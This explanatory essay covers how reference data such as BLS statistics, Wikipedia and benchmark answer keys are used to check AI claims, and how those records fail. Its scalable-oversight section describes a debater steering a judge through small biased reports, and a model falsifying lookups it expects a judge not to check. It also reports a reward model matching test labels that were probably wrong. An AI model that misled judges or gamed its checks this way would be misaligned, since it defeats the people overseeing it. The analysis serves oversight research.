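# Public reference data and the checking of AI claims: how ground truth is produced, how it fails and what keeps it reliable

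## What ground truth is and who produces it

People check an AI system's claims about the world by comparing them with a record they already trust. AI researchers call the trusted answer the *ground truth*. Ground truth comes from measurement or judgement, and it can be wrong. Its source is often *reference data*, the statistics, registers, databases, encyclopedias and other records that people consult to settle factual questions. Statistical offices, scientists and volunteers created many of these records for purposes other than checking AI claims.

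### The record behind one number

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the latest US unemployment rate, and it answers 4.0 percent for November 2026. That answer can be checked against the *Employment Situation News Release* (2026), the monthly jobs report of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency of the US Labor Department. The chatbot is right. Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026) reports that the bureau put the November rate at 4.0 percent and described it as little changed.

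Nobody counted the unemployed to get that number. It comes from a survey of about 60,000 households, and BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note* explains the method. The questions concern one particular week, usually the one containing the 12th of the month. From the answers, BLS classes everyone aged 16 or over as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force. To count as unemployed, a person must have had no work that week, have been available for work, and have made specific efforts to find a job in the previous four weeks. (People who expect their employer to recall them from a layoff need not have searched.) Whether the person receives unemployment benefit makes no difference. The rate is then:

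unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed) × 100

People who give up looking for work drop out of both the numerator and the denominator of the unemployment rate. If 4 people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and one of them stops searching, the rate falls from 4 percent to about 3 percent, even though nobody has found a job. Something like this happened in November, when the rate fell by a tenth of a point while the labour force shrank by about 178,000, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. A chatbot could quote the correct rate and still wrongly conclude from its fall that more people had found work.

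Rainey wrote that unemployment fell in November, and so did the Associated Press in Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). BLS was more careful, with good reason. Its estimate of the monthly change in the unemployment rate has a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either way at the 90 percent confidence level. BLS gives that margin for a rate near 6 percent. It would be a little narrower at 4 percent, but a change of a tenth of a point would still fall well inside it. A chatbot that says unemployment fell therefore agrees with the news reports but claims more than the survey can support, and whoever marks the answer has to decide which of those matters.

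The Census Bureau conducts the survey for BLS. Its field representatives interview households across the country in person and by telephone, and staff at two centres, in Jeffersonville, Indiana, and Tucson, Arizona, make further calls. BLS analyses the answers and publishes the results, normally on the first Friday of the following month. Those who rely on the results include the Federal Reserve officials who set interest rates and businesses deciding whether to hire, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

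Long before any of these interviews, people had to agree on how to measure unemployment. At a meeting of the International Association for Official Statistics, Rafael Diez de Medina of the International Labour Organization traced that effort to the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which dates from 1923 (IAOS, 2022). He said that employers' and workers' organisations help to define the measures alongside governments. If they had chosen a different definition, the ground truth for November would be a different number.

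The unemployment rate is an *official statistic*, a figure that a public body produces under published methods for general use. A *reference database* is a curated, continuously updated collection of records in one field, such as gene sequences or software flaws. Both can supply the answers for a *factuality benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with reference answers that developers use to score how often a model states facts correctly. They also matter for *scalable oversight*, the search for methods by which people or weaker models can judge the work of more capable AI systems, because a checker who can consult a reliable record does not need to match the model's abilities. For example, someone who could not design a labour survey can still check a model's answer against a published unemployment rate of 4.0 percent.

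### Claims that only a record can settle

Many claims can be checked without such a page, because the check doesn't depend on someone having observed an event when it happened. If a model offers a formal proof, a computer can check it line by line. If it claims that a program sorts a list correctly, or that a metal melts at a certain temperature, anyone who doubts it can repeat the test.

A claim about how many Americans were out of work in a given week can be tested only if someone recorded the number at the time. After the 43-day federal government shutdown in 2025, the Labor Department said it could not conduct the October household survey retroactively, as PBS's *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown* reported. It was the first time the department would not publish an unemployment rate, according to The Washington Times (2025). The best answer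 a chatbot can give about that month's rate is that no official figure exists, and if it gives a plausible number instead, there is no official rate to check it against.

The department did recover October's hiring numbers, because they come from employers, who keep payroll records. No one had kept a similar record of who was looking for work.

In practice, people often check claims against records even when a test is possible. A clinical trial can in principle be repeated, but almost everyone who wants to check a claim about a drug will look up the published result instead. Even in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a proof, establishing who proved a theorem first requires archives. Claims purely about what happened in the world can usually be checked only against records.

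### Who pays for the record

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argued in July 2026 that official statistics meet both conditions, and that this is why states have traditionally provided them instead of markets. For example, the Federal Reserve can use the November unemployment rate and leave it just as available to a student, a trade union or an AI company. Once a newspaper has printed the figure, charging other people for it is impractical.

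Each user of a survey can leave the others to pay for it. If a survey costs $10 million and is worth $20 to each of a million people, it is worth twice what it costs. But each person gets it free if the rest pay, and one person's $20 can't fund it, so voluntary payments will tend to fall short. Taxes can raise the money, but a legislature still has to decide how much to spend, and its incentives are not much better. Cutting a survey's budget saves money this year, while the resulting loss of accuracy is a somewhat wider margin of error, spread over millions of people, most of whom will never notice it.

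*Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese 2025), an article for the International Monetary Fund, reports that the BLS budget has fallen by 22 percent since 2010 after inflation. The fall alone doesn't prove that the agency is underfunded, because it may have become more efficient. Stronger evidence comes from the GAO audit, in which officials said a shortage of funds might delay a plan by BLS and the Census Bureau to let households answer online from 2027. The plan is partly meant to lower the cost of collecting data.

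Not all reference data are fully public goods. The keeper of a database can charge a subscription, which prevents free riding but also excludes checkers who cannot afford it. Governments still usually fund national statistics, which creates a conflict of interest because a bad unemployment rate embarrasses the government that pays to measure it.

### Independence from the paymaster

Early plans for official statistics intended them for rulers. In *Public Amateurs, Secret Bureaucrats*, Ian Hacking credits the philosopher Leibniz with proposing a central statistical office in about 1685 for a Prussian state that did not yet exist. Leibniz held that the true measure of a state's power was its population, and that the state needed such an office to know its own power.

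Ernst Engel, who directed Prussia's statistical bureau from 1861, insisted on making its data accessible and understandable to the public. In 1881 he published a pseudonymous attack on Bismarck's protection of agriculture. The encyclopedia entry *Engel, Ernst* reports that the authorities promptly removed him, giving ill health as the reason. Although he had offended them with an opinion on policy rather than a statistic, the head of the bureau evidently kept his job only as long as he did not cross the government.

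Massachusetts founded the first state bureau of labour statistics in the United States in 1869, and its first chief was so close to the labour movement that the controversy almost destroyed it. In 1873 the governor replaced him with Carroll Wright, a former furniture dealer and patent attorney who knew little about statistics or labour but was determined to be impartial. Wright became the first head of the national bureau in 1885, and in 1904 he described its task as "the fearless publication of the facts", whichever party they helped. BLS's *Carroll D. Wright* calls this principle perhaps his greatest accomplishment. An agency is bound to flatter its founder, but the near-collapse in Massachusetts shows that a bureau is of little use to anyone, even the side it seems to favour, if people see it as an advocate.

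Written rules came much later. According to the statistician Jean-Louis Bodin in Malaguerra, Bodin and colleagues (2003), *50 Years of the Conference of European Statisticians*, statistical laws in the two decades after 1945 dealt mainly with confidentiality and coordination, and occasional pressure on statistical offices damaged the integrity of their figures. The American Statistical Association adopted a code of conduct in 1979 and the International Statistical Institute adopted one in 1985, but both codes covered statisticians of every kind and did not address the particular position of an office that takes public money to serve the whole public.

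That changed only after communism collapsed. Under central planning, Bodin (2023) writes in *History of the FPOS*, a statistician's main duty was to check that economic results matched the planners' requirements. After 1989 the same offices had to produce numbers that businesses and voters would believe. In June 1990 Poland's delegation brought a draft "Statistical Convention" to the Conference of European Statisticians, a UN body where statisticians from East and West had met throughout the Cold War. The Conference set up a working group and asked it for a text of the highest possible standing, "without necessarily being a legally binding instrument". Bodin recalls that the drafters, meeting in Budapest in March 1991, decided to put values ahead of technical matters and present them as "Ten Commandments". The Conference adopted the text later that year, and the UN Economic Commission for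 Europe adopted it in April 1992.

The UN then asked countries in other regions for their views. The UN Statistical Commission's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (1993) counts 61 replies, all but two in support. One respondent proposed adding the words "without political intervention" to the first principle. Another considered the reference to a democratic society biased and wanted socialist societies mentioned as well. The Statistical Commission added neither wording. It amended only the preamble and adopted the principles in April 1994. The General Assembly endorsed them on 29 January 2014, after Hungary and 48 co-sponsors introduced a draft resolution, according to a history on the website of BHAS, the statistics agency of Bosnia and Herzegovina.

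In shortened form, the ten principles in UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) are these:

1. Official statistics serve the government, the economy and the public. Agencies compile what is useful and release it impartially.
2. Agencies choose their methods on strictly professional grounds.
3. They explain their sources, methods and procedures.
4. They may comment on misreadings and misuse of statistics.
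5. They may use surveys or administrative records, weighing quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents.
6. They keep individual data confidential and use them only for statistics.
7. The laws and rules of the statistical system are public.
8. Agencies within a country coordinate their work.
9. They use international concepts, classifications and methods.
10. Countries cooperate to improve official statistics everywhere.

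The third principle is especially useful to anyone checking a claim, because without a published method nobody outside BLS would know that a fall of a tenth of a point means very little. The text is weaker on independence than its reputation suggests. The phrase "professional independence" appears only in the preamble, and none of the ten principles covers who may dismiss the head of a statistical office or who guarantees its budget.

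Gero Carletto of the World Bank reminded the 2022 meeting that the principles are not legally binding and that compliance is voluntary. Hermann Habermann, a former US chief statistician, told the same meeting that the United States had at first supported the principles but had not considered them critical to its own system, and that the political climate had since changed the country's position.

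### A ceiling on oversight

The origin of the principles is a small test case for checking an AI system. LLMpedia is an encyclopedia whose articles language models write from what they retained in training, without looking anything up. Its article *United Nations Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, written by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, credits the UN Statistical Commission with drafting the principles. Anyone can find out that this is wrong, because the UN kept the documents and the European statisticians published a history.

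Sources disagree about when the Conference adopted the text. A table in that history puts the session in September 1991, while Bodin's slides put it in June 1991. A 2004 paper of the UN Statistical Commission gives the year as 1992, but the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* gives 1991. June 1991 is almost certainly correct, because the table is in chronological order and its next entry is for 25 June. A checker who had only that history would mark the answer "June 1991" wrong.

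This suggests that oversight of AI claims about the world is no more reliable than the records available to a checker, taken together. One record can correct another, as the slides correct the book. To correct its survey of employers, BLS compares it every year with unemployment insurance records that cover about 97 percent of jobs. This is a weaker claim about oversight than one about any single record, but it still matters because somebody has to keep the second record too.

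Most checking doesn't need much precision. If a chatbot puts November's unemployment rate at 9 percent, its error is far too large for sampling error to explain. Errors in the record matter more when the model is more accurate. Suppose that 2 percent of the reference answers are wrong and that the model's mistakes are independent of them. If the model is wrong 20 percent of the time, fewer than one in ten of its disagreements with the record come from an error in the record. If the model is wrong only 1 percent of the time, about two thirds of them do. If the model was trained on that same record, its mistakes are not independent. It may repeat the record's errors, and the comparison will then show agreement where both are wrong.

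## How reference data are used to check what AI systems say

A long chatbot answer can contain dozens of factual claims, more than most people would look up. To measure their models' accuracy, developers therefore have another AI model compare each claim with Wikipedia or web search results. Several methods of scalable oversight also depend on these sources, though less obviously.

### An automated fact-checker, step by step

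Most automatic fact-checkers follow the design that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes. They split the text into claims, search for evidence on each one, compare the claim with the evidence, and combine the results. For example, they would split "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won her second Nobel Prize in 1911." into separate claims about her birthplace, her birth year and the year of her second Nobel Prize.

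A language model first splits this into three claims, about the place of birth, the year of birth and the prize. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "she" becomes "Marie Curie", and evidence has to be able to confirm or refute it. The program doesn't consult any source yet, but the method already depends on a record of the answer existing. *ElementCheck* (2026) criticises this step because it often introduces noise when checking long texts, whose claims depend on one another. Splitting can also lose part of the meaning. Given the sentence "unemployment fell because hiring recovered", a checker might confirm the fall and the recovery without testing whether one caused the other.

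Next the program searches for evidence. The checker in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), takes five passages from Wikipedia for some purposes and uses Google Search for others. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models as fact-checkers and gave them only the title and snippet of Google's top result. At this step the search engine must find a public page that covers the subject, is up to date and was not written by a chatbot. It is very likely to find such a page about Marie Curie but may not find one about a village mayor.

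A model then compares each claim with the evidence and labels it "supported" or "not supported". It treats the evidence as correct, so it will label a false claim "supported" if the claim matches a mistake in Wikipedia. It can also label a true claim "not supported", because that label covers claims the evidence doesn't mention as well as claims it contradicts.

Finally, the program combines the labels into a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker from Google DeepMind that searches the web for "reputable evidence", quotes it, reasons about it and rates the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common rating. On 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models, this rating matched high-quality human ratings 87.7 percent of the time. Repeating the check reduces the effect of the model's random errors, but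 if all 50 runs find the same mistaken page, they will probably produce the same wrong rating.

Testing a fact-checker also requires a reference record. Lin and colleagues had other models judge the evidence that the 16 models had gathered by comparing it with Wikipedia's material on the same subjects. The comparison was meant to guard against factual errors by the judging models, which is reasonable, but it makes Wikipedia the standard for good evidence.

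### Checking a sentence against a statistical table

Statistics are harder to check, because a statistical office may publish several figures that seem to answer the same question. Suppose that in October 2026 a chatbot writes, "Norland's economy grew by 0.6 percent in the second quarter, faster than in the first." Norland and the figures below are imaginary. The figures show inflation-adjusted growth in its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces.

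| Series | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Growth on the previous quarter, as first published | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Growth on the previous quarter, after a revision in September | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Growth on the same quarter a year earlier, after the revision | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The sentence makes two claims, that growth was 0.6 percent and that it was faster than in the first quarter. To test either, the checker must first choose a series. Growth "in the second quarter" most naturally means growth from the previous quarter, so the relevant rows are the first two. A checker that used the yearly series would find 1.9 percent and conclude that the chatbot was badly wrong.

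The checker also has to determine the reference period, because the sentence gives no year. The chatbot wrote it in October 2026, so it presumably refers to April to June 2026. If the chatbot had copied the sentence from an old article, it might be true of 2025 instead.

The last problem is that the office revised its figures. It first put growth at 0.6 percent, then in September, with fuller data, lowered it to 0.4 percent and raised the figure for the first quarter. Both claims matched the figures first published but are false on the revised ones. The most useful verdict is that the sentence is out of date, which a checker limited to "true" and "false" cannot give. If the chatbot had written that the office *first reported* growth of 0.6 percent, it would have been right. To sort all this out, the checker needs the current table, a description of each series and the dates of the revisions.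 A checker using an undated copy from August would have confirmed the sentence.

*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a program can check claims like these. The researchers took 434 OECD tables, averaging nearly 600,000 rows each, and wrote algorithms to pick out six kinds of fact, such as a country's value in a given year or its place among the top five. A language model turned the facts into 78,503 claims in English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi. The researchers made false versions by altering a number, a rank, a length of time or the direction of a change.

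Their own checker picks the table whose description best matches the claim, writes a database query to pull out the relevant rows, and answers "true", "false" or "not enough information". On claims that human reviewers had approved, it was right 20.4 percent of the time when it had to find the table itself and 42.7 percent when the researchers supplied the right one. Finding the table is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the checker often failed even with the right table. More than half of its verdicts across the test set were "not enough information", although the tables contained the evidence for every claim. It ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, and the best current models would probably do much better.

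They would still need the tables. When Qwen3-30B had to supply a claim's hidden figure from memory, it gave the exact value about 2 percent of the time.

The test is easier than the Norland example in one respect. The researchers dropped figures that the OECD had marked as estimates, and none of their methods for making a false claim uses an outdated number, so a program could get a perfect score and still make mistakes when figures are revised.

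### Where a benchmark gets its answers

A factuality benchmark fixes its reference answers in advance, which avoids the search for evidence. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-part suite from Google, whose parts get their answers from different sources.

| Part | What the model has to do | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | A list of facts that human annotators wrote |
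| Parametric | Answer a short question from memory | An answer that annotators confirmed in Wikipedia |
| Search | Answer a harder question with a search tool | Wikipedia, Google's Knowledge Graph (a database of facts about people, places and things) or human question-writers |
| Grounding | Write a long answer using only a supplied document | The document itself |

The Parametric part began with questions that reflect what many users want to know. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them with the help of a search engine, and the researchers kept only those whose answers were supported by a Wikipedia page in the search results. They then removed every question that any of five freely downloadable models could answer from memory. Three human annotators checked each remaining question and answer against the web, and the question was dropped if they could not find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer.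 This left 2,104 questions, including one about the boiling point of triphosgene (206 °C, with answers from 203 to 206 °C accepted).

Basing the test on Wikipedia makes sense because nearly every language model has probably trained on it, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall something it had seen. However, this limits the test to what Wikipedia covers. The Search part also relies mostly on Wikipedia, which was the starting point for 1,200 of its 1,884 questions. Another 356 started from the Knowledge Graph, and human writers supplied the remaining 328.

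Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test, also grades the answers in the Parametric part. Cheng and colleagues got the same ranking with a mixed panel of graders from three companies, which is reassuring about the grading but doesn't rule out that drafting the answers gave Gemini some advantage.

The Parametric and Search parts both leave out facts that are likely to change. A Parametric question must concern something fixed or include a date, and human raters removed any Search question whose answer might change within five years. These rules keep the reference answers from becoming outdated, but they also exclude questions like "what is the unemployment rate?" Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the suite does not cover fast-changing information.

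### Rewards and human judges

Developers can also use a checker's verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model answer many questions, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If a fact-checker supplies the score, the model learns to write what the checker's sources confirm. On a well-documented subject, this is nearly the same as learning to be accurate. But the training also rewards errors in the sources and discourages true statements that the sources don't cover.

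*Stick to What You Know* does something similar without a reward. It uses a checker's verdicts on a model's own text to build training examples, then scores the trained models with the same kind of checker. The training examples and one of the tests, on biographies, both rely on Wikipedia, so that test may miss errors the model learned from it. A second test uses Google Search and has a better chance of catching them.

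Other methods leave the decision to a person and use AI to help. In Jain and colleagues' study, paid raters working alone were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI checker. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the checker only 60.5 percent. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. When the raters could also see the checker's search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3 percent, though the benefit of seeing this evidence disappeared as they gained practice. Showing them the checker's verdict and confidence as well made them rely on it too much. The method also assumes that good evidence is online and that the AI system selects it fairly.

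Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, are more pessimistic about human judges. They describe a "dependency trap" in which people most want help from AI where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, but need that judgment to know whether they can rely on the AI. Public evidence may not free people from this trap because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

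In the main test, 106 freelancers each answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their final answers were right about 74 percent of the time, no better than GPT-4's 75 percent.

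It is reasonable to trust a source that is usually right, and the freelancers moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so the research helped somewhat. But ten other people who never saw GPT-4's answers averaged 73 percent, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but those two scores suggest that the evidence could be found and that seeing an answer first may have kept others from finding it.

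In another of their experiments, people who first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the AI system had got wrong, but no better overall. Debate builds on the same idea of showing people arguments for opposing answers.

### What a judge can settle in a debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts the computation or points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

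Suppose Alice argues that Norland's growth slowed in the second quarter. She gives its GDP in three successive quarters as 1,000, 1,005 and 1,009 billion crowns and calculates growth of 0.5 and then 0.4 percent. If Bob objects that going from 1,005 to 1,009 is not an increase of 0.4 percent, the judge can do the division. But if Bob says that the last figure should be 1,011, which would put growth at 0.6 percent, the judge can't settle it by logic, because Bob's numbers are as consistent as Alice's. The judge has to check the statistical office's table. If Bob says that Alice should have used yearly growth, the judge has to decide what the original claim meant, because the table contains both series. If both debaters accept the same false figure, the judge will never look it up.

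Theorists call the outside source an *oracle*, a function that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that an oracle can represent human judgment or a database such as the web. In the proofs, the oracle's answers are correct by definition, whereas a real table is correct only if somebody did the survey properly. Chen and colleagues' separate objection to debate is that it requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful, and they doubt that this is realistic.

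A debate between AI systems can reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about another question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. There are many sound arguments that the bridge is unsafe, and the debater can choose those that point towards neglect. In the paper's mathematical model, the debater reports a probability at each step and shifts each report by an amount too small for its opponent to challenge. Over many rounds, the shifts add up to substantial information about the second question. An additional check for reports that keep leaning the same way makes this much harder to do, but requires more work from the judge.

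The judge in this model still reaches the right verdict on the bridge, and the reports are accurate only to within a tolerance. The theorem also measures how much the debate reveals about the cause, and does not show that the judge comes to believe something false. But a debater that can hint at neglect when the maintenance was at fault could presumably also do so when it was not. The judge would have no particular reason to check the maintenance records, because the debate was about something else.

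### How much a judge has to look up

Supporters of these methods can reasonably answer worries about outside evidence by saying that a judge needs very little of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for a computation with *s* elementary steps, the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the step Bob points to, one for the result of that step and two for its inputs.

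Chen and colleagues use a single untrusted model instead of two debaters. The model commits to the answers it got from the oracle, and the judge checks a small sample of them. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by letting the judge reset the model to an earlier state between questions, so that it cannot adapt one answer to another. In their experiment, the judge typically made about 76 lookups, even when the full computation needed 67 million. The oracle was a simple image classifier, so the experiment demonstrates the reduction in lookups but not how well the method would work with a real database.

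Spot checks work only if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the lookups are wrong. A model can then pass off a false result only by falsifying many lookups, and a random sample will probably include one of them. If changing the result requires false answers to at least 5 percent of the lookups, 60 random checks will catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent, however many lookups there are. The claim that most of 10,000 court rulings favoured employers is robust if 70 percent of them did. The claim that Norland's economy grew by 0.6 percent is not robust, because it rests on a single figure, which the judge has to check.

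When only a few lookups are necessary, the judge can make them carefully, going back to original documents instead of accepting the top search result. That would remove many of the weaknesses of automatic fact-checkers, but somebody would still have to maintain just as much reference data. If the model could predict which 76 entries the judge would check, it could falsify the others, so practically all 67 million have to be available and correct. A robust computation can tolerate scattered errors in the record, but may not tolerate a systematic one, such as a survey that misses the same kind of household everywhere.

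In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) propose that the source digitally sign each of its answers. The judge can then confirm where an answer came from without consulting the source again, and needs neither a truthful debater nor a robust computation. But the judge must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret. If Norland's statistical office had signed its first estimate, the signature would prove that the office published 0.6 percent, and it would still be valid after the office lowered the figure to 0.4 percent.

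## Wrong and outdated answers in factuality tests

Like a signed statistic, a factuality benchmark can go out of date, because its reference answers stay fixed when the facts or the best estimates change. Other reference answers were wrong from the start. In both cases, a model loses a point for answering correctly and gains one for giving the benchmark's wrong answer.

### What wrong answers do to a score

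Let *e* be the share of reference answers that are wrong, *a* the model's accuracy on questions whose reference answer is right, and *s* the chance that the model repeats a wrong reference answer. On the share 1 − *e* of questions with a right answer, the model earns its points by being right. On the remaining share *e*, it earns them by repeating the error. Adding the two gives:

score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *es*

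Suppose that 10 percent of a test's reference answers are wrong. Model A is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the reference answer is correct, and never repeats a wrong reference answer. It scores 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent. Model B is less accurate but scores higher. It is right on 90 percent of the questions with correct reference answers and repeats 80 percent of the wrong reference answers, so it scores 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 89 percent.

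| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the reference is right (*a*) | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of repeating a wrong reference (*s*) | 0% | 80% |
| Score | 85.5% | 89% |
| True accuracy | 95% | at most 83% |

B can be right on at most a fifth of the questions with wrong references, so its true accuracy is at most 83 percent. Anyone who chose the model with the higher score would get the one that is wrong more than three times as often.

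This reversal happens only because B repeats far more errors than A. If *s* were the same for both models, A's lead on these questions would shrink only from 5 points to 4.5. With the other numbers unchanged, B overtakes A only if its *s* is above 45 percent. If only 2 percent of the reference answers were wrong, B could not overtake A even by repeating every wrong answer.

Random errors are probably not a major concern, since no model is especially likely to repeat them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity across countries, flipped its judge's verdicts at random in 1,000 simulations. The ranking of models hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The paper notes that this does not rule out systematic bias.

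Errors are not random when the model and the reference answer share an origin. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 model runs gave the same wrong value for one problem, and 21 runs left out the same factor in another. If the researchers had used the majority answer as the reference, they would have marked a correct calculation wrong.

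Measured values of *s* vary widely. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Where an AI judge confirmed that the human label was wrong, three models disagreed with the label 73 to 83 percent of the time, so *s* was 17 to 27 percent. The true value may be higher, because an AI judge could easily miss errors that AI models tend to share.

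*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a reward model similar to the imaginary Model B. Reward models score other models' answers during training, and this one ranks high on a public leaderboard. On preference tests, it agreed with 78 percent of the labels that were probably wrong, compared with 38 percent for similar models. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which.

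Correcting a benchmark's labels can change how models rank. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, in which a model has to judge whether a document supports a statement. They found that 117 labels (6.7 percent) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1 percent) were ambiguous. MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, originally ranked second of nine, just ahead of OpenAI's larger o1. After the researchers fixed or removed the flawed examples, o1 ranked second and MiniCheck fifth. MiniCheck had matched the original labels on the ambiguous examples far more often than o1 had.

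The corrections may have favoured o1 somewhat. Seo and colleagues rechecked only examples on which at least one of four large models disagreed with the label. They left those four models out of the ranking, but two of them were made by OpenAI, which also made o1.

### How many reference answers are wrong

In late 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions for models to answer from memory. It soon became an industry standard, but some of its answers were wrong and many of its questions were nearly the same. For example, 119 were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, cut the set to 1,000 questions.

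Most of the cuts removed duplicates, overrepresented topics and questions whose source websites restrict use by AI companies, rather than questions with wrong answers. When 1,218 questions were left, the researchers compared the sources for each answer and dropped 145 questions, about one in eight, that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. They also corrected some answers and gave numerical ones an acceptable range. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a model can now answer anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees.

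These repairs raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4 without any change to the model. Haas and colleagues then removed some of the easiest remaining questions, which lowered the score to 55.6.

Making a test harder by keeping only the questions that a model appears to fail tends to increase the test's share of wrong reference answers. Suppose that 3 percent of the questions in a pool have wrong reference answers, and that a model's answers match the reference on 90 percent of the other questions and 10 percent of the faulty ones. The test then keeps 10 percent of the questions with correct reference answers and 90 percent of the faulty ones, which raises the share of wrong reference answers from 3 to about 22 percent.

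This probably helps to explain the errors in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that its makers screened against the leading models of the time. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for research, found that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later put the error rate at 18 percent after its own checks.

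The physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of them closely and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue assumed a limit of 10 million load cycles, although 1 million is equally standard.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam. They judged 668 questions sound, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the 1,143 already had correct answers and needed only a better explanation, which does not affect the score. Some corrections are also debatable. One question concerned a technique in which one language model accepts or rejects text drafted by another, and asked how often it would accept a draft if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly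 less than always, because of small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic. The revised answer is always, which is right in theory.

On questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer, the seven models in their results had matched the original reference only 8 to 20 percent of the time, but were right 43 to 52 percent of the time after the corrections. Their scores on the full exam rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points, and their order stayed the same except that one tie was broken. The formula predicts this when no model repeats many of the errors. The gains may be a little too large because AI models helped find and repair the faults, although human experts made the final decisions.

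Wrong reference answers also put a ceiling on scores. If a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong, a perfect model scores 1 − *e*, because it never repeats those errors. The Center for AI Safety, another of the exam's makers, now maintains a continually corrected version called HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes it as a version researchers can move to once the best models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

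Correcting one benchmark doesn't correct the others built from it. Land and Bikel found that later benchmarks had copied errors unchanged from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12 percent of the original labels in the validation set of ImageNet, an image dataset, were wrong, and that its problems had spread to the test sets derived from it. They had expected to write the labelling rules in advance, but had to keep revising them as difficult pictures turned up.

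### Finding the errors

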